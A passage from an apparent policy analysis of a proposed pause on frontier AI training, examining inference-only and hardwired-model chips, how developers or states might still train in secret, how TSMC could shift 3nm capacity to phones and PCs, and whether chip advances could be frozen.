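The backward pass uses $x$ again, so chips have to store each layer's inputs until the backward pass reaches that layer, or recalculate them then. During inference, they can discard most of these numbers immediately. Training programs also usually keep a more precise copy of each weight and running averages of its recent adjustments. With a common method, this takes about 16 bytes per weight. The table applies that figure to DeepSeek-V3.2, the 671-billion-parameter model from the earlier example.

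| | Running the model | Training the model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token, for each weight used | About 2 | About 6 |
| Weights | Stay the same | Change at every step |
| Memory for weights and related data | About 670 GB, or 3 B300s | About 10,700 GB, or 38 B300s |
| Intermediate results | Mostly discarded at once | Stored or recalculated for the backward pass |
| Chips that must exchange results | The few that share one copy | All the chips in the run |

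In practice, the largest difference between running and training a model is how much the chips must communicate. With three B300s per copy, 99,000 chips could run 33,000 copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 without any data passing between copies. In one ordinary training run, the same 99,000 chips would all have to combine their results at every step.

### Restrictions that designers could build in

Holliday says that inference-only chips would restrict the operations that training needs. This is difficult because training's backward pass consists of matrix multiplications, just like the forward pass. A chip restricted to multiplying incoming numbers by stored weights couldn't run a language model, because the model also compares each new token with earlier ones. This step, called attention, multiplies two sets of numbers that both depend on the text, and calculating the adjustments to the weights requires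 the same kind of multiplication.

Many chips already sold for inference can also train models. *Mechanisms to Verify* cites a blog post about training on Amazon's Inferentia and suggests that owners could probably repurpose some other inference chips without much effort. Chips with an inflexible order of operations may be harder to convert. Google announced its first TPU, an inference chip, in May 2016 and deployed TPU v2, its first training supercomputer, a year later, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as options for both frontier training and high-volume inference. Regulators therefore couldn't rely on a company's marketing to tell whether a chip can train models.

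They could instead limit a chip's arithmetic speed, which matters more for training than for writing text. American export controls did something similar, and Nvidia responded with the H20 for Chinese customers. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* called the chip a significant gap in the controls because it gave China strong access to hardware for inference. Slow arithmetic and fast memory would be an advantage in a training pause. But a developer could still match an H100's arithmetic speed with about seven H20s, so the limit would make training more expensive without preventing it.

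Limits on communication between chips would hinder training more than running models. University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* describes a proposal for "compute caps", built-in limits on how many other chips each chip can connect with. If chips could form groups of no more than 64, a group could easily run DeepSeek-V3.2, but a training run on 100,000 chips would have to send results between groups over ordinary networks. At two bytes per weight, each group would send about 1,300 GB at every step. This would take about 18 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, whereas a step normally takes seconds.

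Some training methods let groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging results, so a determined developer could partly get around the limit. A strict limit would also make inference more expensive, because providers can often serve very large models more efficiently by spreading them over many chips.

Another option is a lock that lets a chip load only models that a regulator has signed with a cryptographic key. Holliday mentions that inference-only chips could be restricted to approved models. Since training changes the weights at every step, each new version would lack a valid signature. The lock would work only as long as it resisted tampering, and a government that wanted to break it would have the chips for years. *Mechanisms to Verify* predicts that people would try hard to overcome any such limitation.

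### Chips with a model built in

Building a model's weights into the chip's circuit is the surest way to stop people from changing the weights. Eichengreen and colleagues give such model-specific chips as an example of what factories could make during the pause.

Taalas's first product, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. AI Central's *Hardwired* explains that the factory fixes the weights permanently in memory when it makes the chip. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says that a single transistor can store four bits and perform the multiplication that uses them. A smaller amount of rewritable memory holds the conversation and optional adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

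TSMC makes the HC1 on its six-nanometre process. The die measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that standard lithography can print. Taalas claims that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200 and eight to nine times as many as Cerebras's system. It also says that a card with one chip draws about 200 watts and that ten cards fit in an ordinary air-cooled server. AI Central found no published independent tests of these claims.

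The HC1 needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging, so manufacturers could produce chips like it without competing for the scarcest parts of today's accelerators. A government could also cap HBM to restrict training-capable chips, while chips like the HC1 kept existing models running.

Nobody has shown that the method works for a frontier model. At the HC1's density, DeepSeek-V3.2 would need 84 chips, more than TSMC can cut from one wafer. Three B300s, which together use six large processor dies plus HBM, can hold the same model. The 84 chips might still be cheaper per token if they served enough users, and a newer process would fit more weights on each chip. Frontier models may be larger than DeepSeek-V3.2, but their developers generally don't publish the sizes.

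Companies have had little reason to build model-specific chips for frontier models, which soon become outdated. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* describes the approach as unsuitable for cloud services and other uses that change quickly. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that a pause on new frontier models would make these chips more attractive, because the best available model would stay the best for years.

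These chips would also add nothing to the compute overhang, because their owners could not use them for training when the pause ended. The chips would lose much of their value once better models appeared, so their owners would have a financial reason to want the pause to continue.

### Using inference to help with training

A chip that cannot change a model's weights can still contribute to training. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models at tasks such as reasoning and programming. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference and often takes most of the computing power.

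Suppose a secret training run required one million H100-equivalents, with 80% of the work spent generating the model's attempts at training tasks. If the developer could do that part on legal inference-only chips, it would need to hide only 200,000 training-capable H100-equivalents. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of rapid growth in inference depend crucially on whether companies use it to serve customers or as part of training.

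Holliday told Nautilus that inference-only chips would prevent people or earlier models from training new models. This is true of training on those chips, but models running on them could still generate training data for use on other chips.

How useful these chips would be for reinforcement learning depends on their design. Reinforcement learning works best when the latest version of the model writes the attempts, so developers keep loading updated weights. A chip with built-in weights, or one that loads only signed models, would prevent this. On the HC1, a developer might get around the restriction by repeatedly updating an adapter while leaving the main model unchanged. Regulators would therefore have to approve adapters as well as models.

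Even with no adapters, a developer could save the best answers from a fixed model and train a different model on them. No restriction on the inference chip can prevent this, because the chip's purpose is to produce answers. Governments would have to ensure that the developer had no large supply of chips capable of training.

### More inference can raise capability

Developers can also get better results from an existing model by letting it reason for longer or try more solutions, or by running many copies at once. During a hardwired pause, factories could keep adding inference capacity, so AI systems could become more capable even if nobody trained a new model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. It adds that the two workloads may become harder to tell apart, which would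 complicate inspections of the old chips.

Approved models could also do AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that if a model is capable of restricted research, governments have to ensure that nobody uses it for that. Because inference requires relatively few chips, they could be highly confident of this only if they monitored virtually all the relevant clusters. A model running on inference-only hardware might discover a more efficient training method, which a developer could then use on other chips. Holliday's claim that inference-only chips would prevent self-improvement applies only to training new models on those chips.

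More research would also make an agreement harder to sustain. In Gan's example, two countries pause while their computing power keeps growing, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. By then a secret advance would take so little time that the monitoring needed to deter it would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. Both results depend on assumed inputs, but they are far short of ten years.

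Inference-only chips would avoid this problem if they added nothing to the research capacity of a country that cheated. If they also helped with experiments and reinforcement learning, the time available to respond would still shrink, though more slowly than in Gan's example. A limit on total inference capacity would help, but would also remove some of the economic benefits that inference-only chips are meant to preserve.

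### Cheaper training and missing chips

Eichengreen and colleagues accept that more efficient training would make cheating easier to hide. They are confident it would be detected because frontier runs would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A run ten times as large as the estimate for GPT-6 Astra would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents with today's methods. If better methods halved this requirement every year, the same run would need about 78,000 after five years and 2,400 after ten. A site with 2,400 would be smaller than those MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find.

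The rate of improvement during a pause is hard to predict. Researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, which should slow progress. But approved models might generate ideas for new methods, and scientists at the preserves might discover some while working on other problems. If the preserves published all their results, potential cheaters would learn these methods too.

A small gap in the register of old chips could also leave enough for a secret training run. If governments found 99% of the 55 million H100-equivalents that existed at the start, they would miss 550,000, more than twice the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. These would probably belong to many different owners, and a cheater would have to collect, connect and power them without anyone noticing. But if the number of chips needed kept halving for ten years, the larger run would need only 2,400, or about one in every 23,000 of the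 original stock. Many of the old chips might have failed by then, but a government could keep this many in storage or repair them.

Eichengreen and colleagues agree that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census. They also argue that the United States and China would deal with each other repeatedly, so a country that cheated might lose more from the collapse of the agreement than it gained by cheating. That would deter a government that expected to be caught. The deterrent would weaken as training required fewer chips and cheating became harder to detect.

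### If an approved model proves unsafe

Cloud companies can now respond quickly when they find a problem with a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how they can limit a customer's use, suspend the customer or withdraw a version of the model. They can then load a different model onto the same chips. But if a model is built into the chip, correcting or replacing it requires a new chip, as ETN notes.

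Safety tests before approval would reduce the risk but couldn't rule out someone finding a flaw years later. The owner could then put filters around the model, load an adapter if the chip allowed it, or switch the chip off. If hospitals or banks depended on the chips, switching them all off might be very disruptive.

Gan models the danger of using an existing AI system separately from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause removes the danger from new training, but each month of use still carries some risk, which declines as safety research advances. If the weights were built into the chip, that research might help less, because owners couldn't apply improvements that required retraining the system.

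| Design | Main obstacle to training | How owners could correct a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU under inspection | Inspectors | Load new weights |
| Ordinary commercial inference chip | Often only higher cost | Load new weights |
| Chip that loads only signed models | Cryptographic lock | Load newly approved weights |
| Built-in model with adapters | Main weights cannot change | Add a filter or load an adapter |
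| Built-in model without adapters | No weights can change | Add a filter or replace the chip |

Governments would have to choose between easier repairs and stronger protection against training. Signed models look like the best compromise if engineers can make a lock that a state can't break, which nobody has shown is possible. Built-in models would be safer where the task is narrow and a failure would do little harm.

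### Market power

Eichengreen and colleagues warn that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position. During the pause, no new company could train a competing frontier model. A customer that had bought chips with one developer's model built in would have to buy new hardware to switch to another developer's model.

Some observers suspect that the leading companies would benefit from a slowdown. Maya Mikhailov, chief executive of Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that training costs billions of dollars while most business customers don't use the newest models. She also expects a slowdown to lead to regulation that would hurt cheaper open and Chinese models. The analyst Gil Luria says in the Los Angeles Times's *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) that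 Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to shape regulation and use it to prevent competition. Both were discussing a general slowdown in September 2026, before the hardwired pause appeared, but their concern applies even more to a plan in which governments decide which models may run.

Eichengreen and colleagues do not specify what regulation they have in mind. Governments could limit prices or require developers to license their models to any chipmaker. They could also approve open models, such as the one in the HC1, which several manufacturers could then build into competing chips. But open models trail the best private ones, and a pause would preserve that gap. Every developer would also have a strong incentive to finish one last model in time for approval, which could speed up training in the months before the pause.

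## Could chip factories switch to civilian products?

Factories could switch their most advanced wafer lines from AI chips to phone and PC processors, which they already make on the same machines. Finding buyers would be harder, because AI now accounts for more than half of TSMC's three-nanometre output, and phone and PC makers would absorb all of that capacity only if prices fell steeply. Lines that package AI accelerators have few other large customers.

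### How much capacity AI uses

TSMC publishes its revenue by node and by use. The table combines TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), which covers the end of 2025, with the latest results from Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026).

| Share of TSMC's revenue | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **By node (wafer revenue)** | | |
| 2nm | Not listed | 8% |
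| 3nm | 28% | 33% |
| 5nm | 35% | 28% |
| 7nm | 14% | 10% |
| Older nodes | 23% | 21% |
| **By use** | | |
| High-performance computing, including AI | 55% | 68% |
| Phones | 32% | 21% |
| Cars | 5% | 4% |
| Other | 8% | 7% |

The high-performance category overstates AI's share because it also includes PC processors and game console chips, as Tom's Hardware points out. Phone makers' spending at TSMC stayed nearly flat, at about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $9.8 billion a year later, while TSMC's total revenue rose from $33.1 billion to $46.7 billion.

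Most of TSMC's wafers come from nodes other than 3nm. TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). TechNode (2026) reports 3nm capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. At the upper figure, 3nm would account for about 12% of TSMC's wafers and a third of its wafer revenue.

The best public estimate of AI's share of those wafers comes from Chiam, Xie and Wang's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026). They calculate that AI takes just under 60% of 3nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is much lower, at 12% of leading-edge wafers. Epoch counted only accelerators from four designers, whereas Chiam and colleagues include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. They also look only at 3nm, the node to which all the main accelerator families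 are moving in 2026.

### Which equipment can switch

A fab changes products mainly by changing its masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. The lithography, etching and deposition machines stay the same. A company with a new design has to pay for a set of masks, run test wafers and check that the chips are reliable, which takes months. Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel already sell 3nm processors, so they could order more of those instead of starting a new design.

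TSMC can also move a line from one node to another with some new equipment. It is converting 5nm lines to 3nm, according to TechNode.

CoWoS packaging lines are less flexible because phone and PC processors don't use HBM. Some server processors and networking chips need similar packaging, but in much smaller quantities. TSMC has been expanding CoWoS capacity by about 80% a year, according to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog account of a company event. One of the new plants, a former LCD factory, should package more than 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026.

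Governments could close most CoWoS lines without hurting phone or PC buyers, but the closures would also have to cover packaging companies other than TSMC. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's customers have already used Amkor and ASE for this work, and that Google's and Amazon's chips are beginning to use Intel's alternative.

### Turning 100,000 wafers a month into phones and PCs

Suppose a cap freed 100,000 3nm wafers a month. That is slightly less than 60% of the 180,000 that TSMC could reach by early in the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). The number of complete dies on a round wafer is approximately

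$$n \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

where $d$ is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimetres, and $A$ is the area of one die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge.

Apple's A19 Pro phone processor measures 98.6 square millimetres, according to Notebookcheck. *MediaTek Dimensity 9500 die shot showcases noticeably larger chip* (Ganti, 2025) gives about 126 and 141 for its main competitors. A size of 120 is therefore reasonable for the example. For PCs, the forum post *Interesting look at Snapdragon X die* gives 165.9 for Apple's M4 and 169.6 for Qualcomm's Snapdragon X Elite.

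TSMC doesn't publish its yields. Taiwan News reported nearly 70% for 2nm chips in pilot production, and 3nm has been in volume production since 2023, so the example assumes 80%.

| | Phone processors | PC processors |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 120 mm² | 168 mm² |
| Complete dies per wafer | 528 | 369 |
| Working chips per wafer | 422 | 295 |
| Chips per year from 100,000 wafers a month | 507 million | 355 million |
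| Current world sales of devices per year | 1,055 million | About 250 million |
| Chips as a share of device sales | 48% | 141% |

The phone sales figure is a forecast for 2026 from *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). The PC figure is four times the third-quarter sales of 62.7 million reported in Engadget's *IDC* (2026).

The freed wafers could supply processors for half of the world's new phones, or for every new PC with plenty left over. Those devices already have processors, so manufacturers would have to sell more devices or put better chips in them to use the wafers.

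Phone and PC sales have both fallen in 2026, so they have room to grow. A return to 2025 levels would add about 210 million phones and 63 million PCs a year. Even if every one of them had a 3nm processor, they would use only about 60,000 wafers a month, or 60% of the capacity freed by a cap on AI chips. If AI's share of 3nm output reached 86% in 2027 and total capacity were 180,000 wafers a month, a cap would free 155,000, and the same recovery would use less than 40% of that.

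The example also leaves out the 5nm lines. Nvidia makes its Blackwell chips on a version of that process, and Chiam and colleagues expect Blackwell to outsell Rubin throughout 2026. A cap would free those lines too. If phone makers then moved their cheaper models from 5nm to 3nm, they would leave still more 5nm capacity idle.

Chips for ordinary servers could use some of the remaining factory capacity. Chiam and colleagues say that many cloud and business servers are due for replacement over the next few years, but they don't estimate how many wafers replacing them would require.

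### The price at which buyers would take them

TSMC's third-quarter 3nm revenue works out to at most about $29,000 a wafer. The true price is somewhat lower because total revenue includes packaging and other services. Wccftech gives an estimate of $30,000 for a 2nm wafer, so $25,000 is a plausible round figure for 3nm. At that price, each phone chip in the example would cost $59 and each PC chip $85, before packaging, testing and the designer's profit.

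Makers of phones sold at the 2026 average price of $581 can afford that, but they already buy advanced chips, so most of the remaining growth would have to come from cheap phones. Assuming the maker of a cheap phone could spend $15 on its processor, TSMC would have to sell the wafer for about $6,300, a quarter of the present price.

At TSMC's overall gross margin of 66.4%, a $25,000 wafer costs about $8,400 to make, including depreciation of the machines. Selling it for $6,300 would be an accounting loss. TSMC might still accept that price for a while, because it has already paid for the machines and needs only to cover materials, electricity and wages. But it would have no reason to build more lines, and would probably cancel some of the 20 factories it has under construction. Cancelling them would help the pause, because they could otherwise make accelerators later.

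Cheaper processors would lower PC prices only slightly. Mynavi News' *世界PC出荷が約20%減、メモリ・SSDの価格高騰が直撃* (2026) reports figures from the research firm Omdia for a standard PC that sold for $699 in early 2025. Its parts cost $435 then and $699 by the third quarter of 2026. The processor's share of that cost fell from 30% to 21%, or about $147, so halving its price would reduce the total cost of parts by a tenth. Memory and storage rose from about $70 to $294, and returning to the old price would reduce the total by a third.

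Civilian customers could therefore buy only some of the wafers no longer used for AI chips at close to current prices. The rest would sell for too little to cover the cost of a modern fab, so governments would probably have to subsidise fabs if they wanted every production line to stay busy.

### Who would benefit

Phone, PC and console makers have all lost sales during the AI boom, mainly because memory has become expensive. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that memory costs have risen about 350% since last year and forecasts no recovery in phone sales before 2028. The research firm Counterpoint forecasts that smartphone shipments will fall 13.9% in 2026 and 6% in 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026).

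Buyers of cheap phones have suffered most. In 2025, manufacturers shipped 173 million phones costing less than $100. Popal and colleagues report that shipments of these phones fell almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. iPhone shipments should fall by only 1.3% over the year.

The three main estimates of PC shipments in the third quarter all show a drop of 20% to 22%. ITPro's *Gartner* (2026) quotes an analyst who attributes the drop to higher prices and scarce parts, which manufacturers have reserved for more expensive models.

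These buyers would gain most if memory makers also switched their HBM lines to ordinary memory, which would raise its supply by about 28%. If governments redirected only TSMC, phone makers would have plenty of processors but still not enough memory.

Apple is the clearest example of a company that is also short of processors. Tim Cook, then its chief executive, told Reuters that the main constraint last spring was a shortage of advanced chipmaking capacity, particularly for Macs (*Apple disappoints with forecast dogged by supply chain struggles*, 2026). Apple once had nearly all of TSMC's 3nm capacity, but SemiAnalysis projects that it will get less than half at 2nm. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* forecasts that Nvidia will replace Apple as TSMC's largest customer in 2026, accounting for 22% of TSMC's revenue to Apple's 18%.

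Console makers would gain less from the wafers, because most current consoles use processors from nodes of six nanometres or older. Console prices have still risen sharply. In May the average PlayStation 5 in the United States sold for $672, a third more than a year earlier, according to UNIAN's *Занадто дорого* (2026). Microsoft added $100 to the price of every Xbox in August, and Nintendo raised the Switch 2 from $449.99 to $499.99 in September. TechRadar's *‘Every price rise this generation has been a test’* considers AI only part of the reason, so a cap might not reverse all of these increases.

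### Cars and appliances

Carmakers would gain little from spare 3nm capacity, although the chip shortage of 2021 hurt them badly. A car contains many chips that control motors, read sensors or manage power. Smaller transistors don't improve these functions much, and some of the chips need high voltages or built-in permanent memory that the newest processes don't offer. TSMC develops special versions of older processes for such chips. It qualified a 16nm memory technology for cars in 2025, and it makes the chips that drive phone displays on a 28nm process.

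Manufacturers could redesign some of these chips for newer nodes, but they would have to repeat years of safety testing and pay far more per wafer. The computers that run driver assistance and dashboard screens are an exception, and MediaTek already makes some car chips on 3nm. Cars account for only 4% of TSMC's revenue across all nodes, so even rapid growth in car chips would fill few advanced production lines. Appliances need even less computing power.

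### Switching back, and graphics cards

A fab that makes phone processors can still make accelerators. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC moved about 109,000 3nm wafers, a quarter of its 2026 total for phones, to AI chips, it could make 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs. At that ratio, the 1.2 million wafers a year in the example could make 7.7 million Rubins, with as much computing power as about 61 million H100s. That is almost twice the AI computing power projected to be produced in 2026.

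To resume making AI chips, TSMC would need high-bandwidth memory and packaging as well as wafers. A government could make a quick return to AI chip production much harder by closing the packaging lines and converting the memory lines, in addition to redirecting the wafer lines.

Consumer graphics cards raise a different problem, because they are civilian products that can train AI models. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has a die of about 750 square millimetres, made on a version of TSMC's 5nm process. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs 20% to 40% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, depending on the precision of the sums. If 70% of the dies were usable, 10,000 wafers a month would yield about 5.9 million cards a year, or 1.2 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40,000 wafers a month, the yearly total would be 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents, around the level at which a cap would stop the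 total stock of AI computing power from growing.

Most of these cards would go to gamers, and a developer would struggle to collect hundreds of thousands of them unnoticed. The cards would also be a poor substitute for accelerators while those were available, because they have little memory and no fast links between them. But during a long pause they might be the best hardware on sale, and Nvidia could design larger versions with more memory if the rules exempted anything sold as a gaming product.

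In October 2023 the United States extended its export controls to the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, and Nvidia responded by making a slightly slower version for China. A production cap would need a similar performance limit for graphics cards, and probably limits on their memory and connections. Without a performance limit, factories could comply with an order to make civilian products and still add millions of H100-equivalents a year.

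## Can advances in chip technology be frozen?

Governments could keep AI chips near their present quality by allowing factories to make only designs from an approved list. A ban on new process nodes alone would do much less, because most of the improvement in Nvidia's chips since 2016 has come from larger chips and circuits built for AI. Research is the hardest activity to police, and a ban on it would take years to affect the chips on sale.

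### Why a cap on the number of chips leaks

The speed of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic has risen by 36% a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, new chips would be 2.5 times as fast after three years and 22 times as fast after ten. Suppose governments allowed 3.6 million chips a year, which is 9 million H100-equivalents if every chip is a B300. The same number of chips would provide 23 million H100-equivalents a year after three years and 195 million after ten, more than five times the output projected for 2026.

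Performance per dollar has grown faster still. Epoch AI puts the increase at 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that pace, buyers would get 3.3 times as much computing power per dollar after three years and 54 times as much after ten. The long-run rate is closer to 30% a year. In the recent period, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the 49% rate continued while spending stayed at its 2026 level, the world's stock of AI chips would reach about 300 million H100-equivalents after three years, compared with 235 million at the long-run rate.

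Companies could also respond to a cap on the number of chips by making each chip bigger. TSMC's packaging roadmap to 2029 includes a wafer-sized unit that would hold 64 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 by the Numbers* (2026). Nvidia's Rubin has eight. If the larger unit's processing power grew in proportion to its memory, it would equal about 64 H100s, and a regulator might still count it as one chip.

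A cap on total computing power avoids this problem. If the cap stayed at 9 million H100-equivalents a year, manufacturers would have to make fewer chips as performance improved, about 1.4 million a year after three years and 170,000 a year after ten.

Governments would still have to choose what to measure. Epoch AI's price figures and US export controls both use a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. By this measure, a chip that can do twice as many operations on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers gets the same score for both. If developers learned to train well with 4-bit numbers, they could get twice as many operations from the same allowance.

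Peak speed also doesn't show how much of that speed developers can use. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a range of 20% to 70% for training. If better memory and faster links raised a cluster's usable share from 40% to 60%, its owner could do 50% more training on the same permitted chips. A cap on computing power therefore works best with some limit on hardware quality as well.

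### Where past improvements came from

A comparison of two Nvidia chips gives a rough idea of what a freeze on process nodes would stop. In Epoch AI's data, the P100 of 2016 performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 GPU sold as the B300, performs 2,500 trillion, about 130 times as many. By Nvidia's specifications, the older chip has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon, and the newer one has 208 billion on about 1,600. The gain therefore breaks down as follows:

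$$130 \approx \underbrace{2.6}_{\text{silicon area}} \times \underbrace{5.2}_{\text{transistors per mm}^2} \times \underbrace{9.6}_{\text{work per transistor}}$$

The last factor comes mostly from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) lists tensor cores and 16-bit units as hardware that Nvidia added for AI. Nvidia's 2017 V100 chip does about 31 trillion 16-bit operations a second on its ordinary circuits and 120 trillion on its tensor cores. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Blackwell Ultra is only 8.6 times as fast as the P100.

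If transistors had stopped shrinking in 2016, the other two factors would still multiply to 25. The real result would have been lower, because smaller transistors also use less power, and a chip of Blackwell's size built from 2016 transistors would have been very hard to cool. Nvidia also can't repeat the gain from first adding tensor cores. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which models GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, explains almost all of their progress by transistor size and the number of cores. Smaller transistors also help designers fit more cores on a chip.

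More recently, Nvidia improved its chips without moving to a new node. TSMC makes both the H100 and Blackwell on versions of its 5nm process, but Blackwell Ultra is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At the end of 2025, it also provided 2.3 times as much performance per dollar, partly because of faster 4-bit arithmetic.

Nvidia got most of the extra speed by joining two large dies, so each chip uses twice as much silicon. The same number of wafers therefore provides only about a quarter more 16-bit computing power. A node freeze would work much better if governments also limited how many wafers TSMC used for AI chips.

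| Source of improvement | Example | Would a node freeze stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | 5.2 times as many per square millimetre since 2016 | Yes, beyond nodes already in use |
| Larger or joined dies | Blackwell's two dies | No |
| Specialised circuits | Tensor cores | No |
| Lower precision | Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can double speed | No |
| Memory | HBM4 in Rubin | No, unless it also covers memory |
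| Networking | Fast groups of 72 GPUs with Blackwell, up from 8 with the H100 | No |
| Better yields | Fewer faulty dies on each wafer | No |

Transistors in AI chips would keep shrinking for a while after a freeze, because AI chips usually move to a new node later than phone chips. Accelerators are only now moving to 3nm and TSMC already makes 2nm chips, so a freeze at the start of 2027 would still let accelerators advance by one node. Fabs also make fewer faulty chips as they gain experience with a process. Semiconductor Engineering reports TSMC's claim that defects on its 2nm process are falling faster than they did at 3nm. If the share of chips that work rose from 70% to 85%, each wafer would produce about a fifth more working chips.

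### What is due next

TSMC plans four new processes by 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Their names refer to tenths of a nanometre, so A16 is a 1.6nm-class process. The first was due in late 2026 but has slipped to 2027. A13 will follow A14 by a year, according to TSMC (2026). The expected gain for A14 comes from TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026), and the gain for A13 comes from TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*. The dates for Intel and Samsung come from plans the companies gave in 2025 and may have changed.

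| Process | Planned production | What the company has said |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC A16 | 2027 | Supplies power from the back of the chip |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | 10–15% faster than TSMC's 2nm process at the same power |
| TSMC A13 | 2029 | 6% less die area than A14, with compatible design rules |
| TSMC A12 | 2029 | A 1.2nm-class process |
| Intel 14A | Early production in 2027 | 15–20% more performance per watt than Intel's 18A |
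| Samsung 1.4nm | 2029 | Postponed from 2027 |

These steps are small compared with the usual improvement in AI chips. TSMC also says that A14 can match the speed of its 2nm process with up to 30% less power, or about 1.4 times as much work per watt. The trend Rahman describes in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* would give 2.7 times as much work per watt in three years. Most of that gain would have to come from sources that a node freeze would not affect.

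New nodes could matter more over a ten-year pause. A 2021 estimate cited by Epoch AI is that manufacturers could still increase transistor density 20- to 100-fold. Reaching the upper end depends on whether they can stack layers of circuits without losing too much to wiring and power.

ASML's newest machines use High-NA EUV lithography. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. It determines the smallest feature a machine can print:

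$$\text{smallest feature} \approx k_1 \frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, 13.5 nanometres for all EUV machines, and $k_1$ depends on the manufacturing process. High-NA machines raise NA from 0.33 to 0.55, so they can print features about 1.7 times smaller. ASML claims this allows up to 2.9 times as many transistors in the same area. Each machine costs about $400 million, according to DriversCloud (2026).

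A ban on shipments of High-NA EUV machines would disrupt Intel's plans but not TSMC's. As of 2025, Intel planned to use the machines for its 14A process. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has no plans to use them for any node through 2029. TSMC can print finer patterns on ordinary EUV machines by exposing a layer more than once.

### Where governments could draw the line

| What governments restrict | When new chips stop improving | What can still improve |
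|---|---|---|
| Shipments of new tools | After several years | Anything companies can make with existing machines |
| Volume production on new nodes | Immediately for new nodes | Designs on existing nodes, memory and packaging |
| AI chip designs | Within months, as fabs finish their current wafers | Yields, networking and software |
| Research | After several years | Processes and designs already under development |

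A ban on volume production at new nodes would be fairly easy to check, because few plants make leading-edge chips. But it would hold back phone chips unless governments exempted them, and it wouldn't cover most of the ways AI chips improve.

A list of approved designs would cover more of the advances in chip technology. Regulators could permit the B300 and Google's current TPUs, for example, but no successor with more computing power. This would keep denser transistors, larger dies and new number formats out of AI chips, while phone makers could continue to use newer nodes. Governments would need a separate limit on how many approved dies companies could join in one package or connect over fast links.

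Fabs would be a natural place to enforce the list, since they can't make a chip without the full pattern for every layer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that chip manufacturers can see a great deal about the designs they make, and that inspectors could also take finished chips apart to work out their performance. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the readiness of fab inspections and equipment controls as medium, meaning they still need significant work. It rates the readiness of a verified fab shutdown as high, with no technological hurdles.

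The same paper outlines a moratorium on all new AI computing hardware, which it describes as easy for rival states to verify independently. Inspectors would not have to judge whether one chip was better than another. A freeze only on chip advances would be somewhat harder to verify, but factories could keep supplying chips.

If phone chips could keep advancing, TSMC would also keep developing processes that it could use for AI chips when the freeze ended, which would make it easier for the industry to catch up.

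### Restrictions on hardware research

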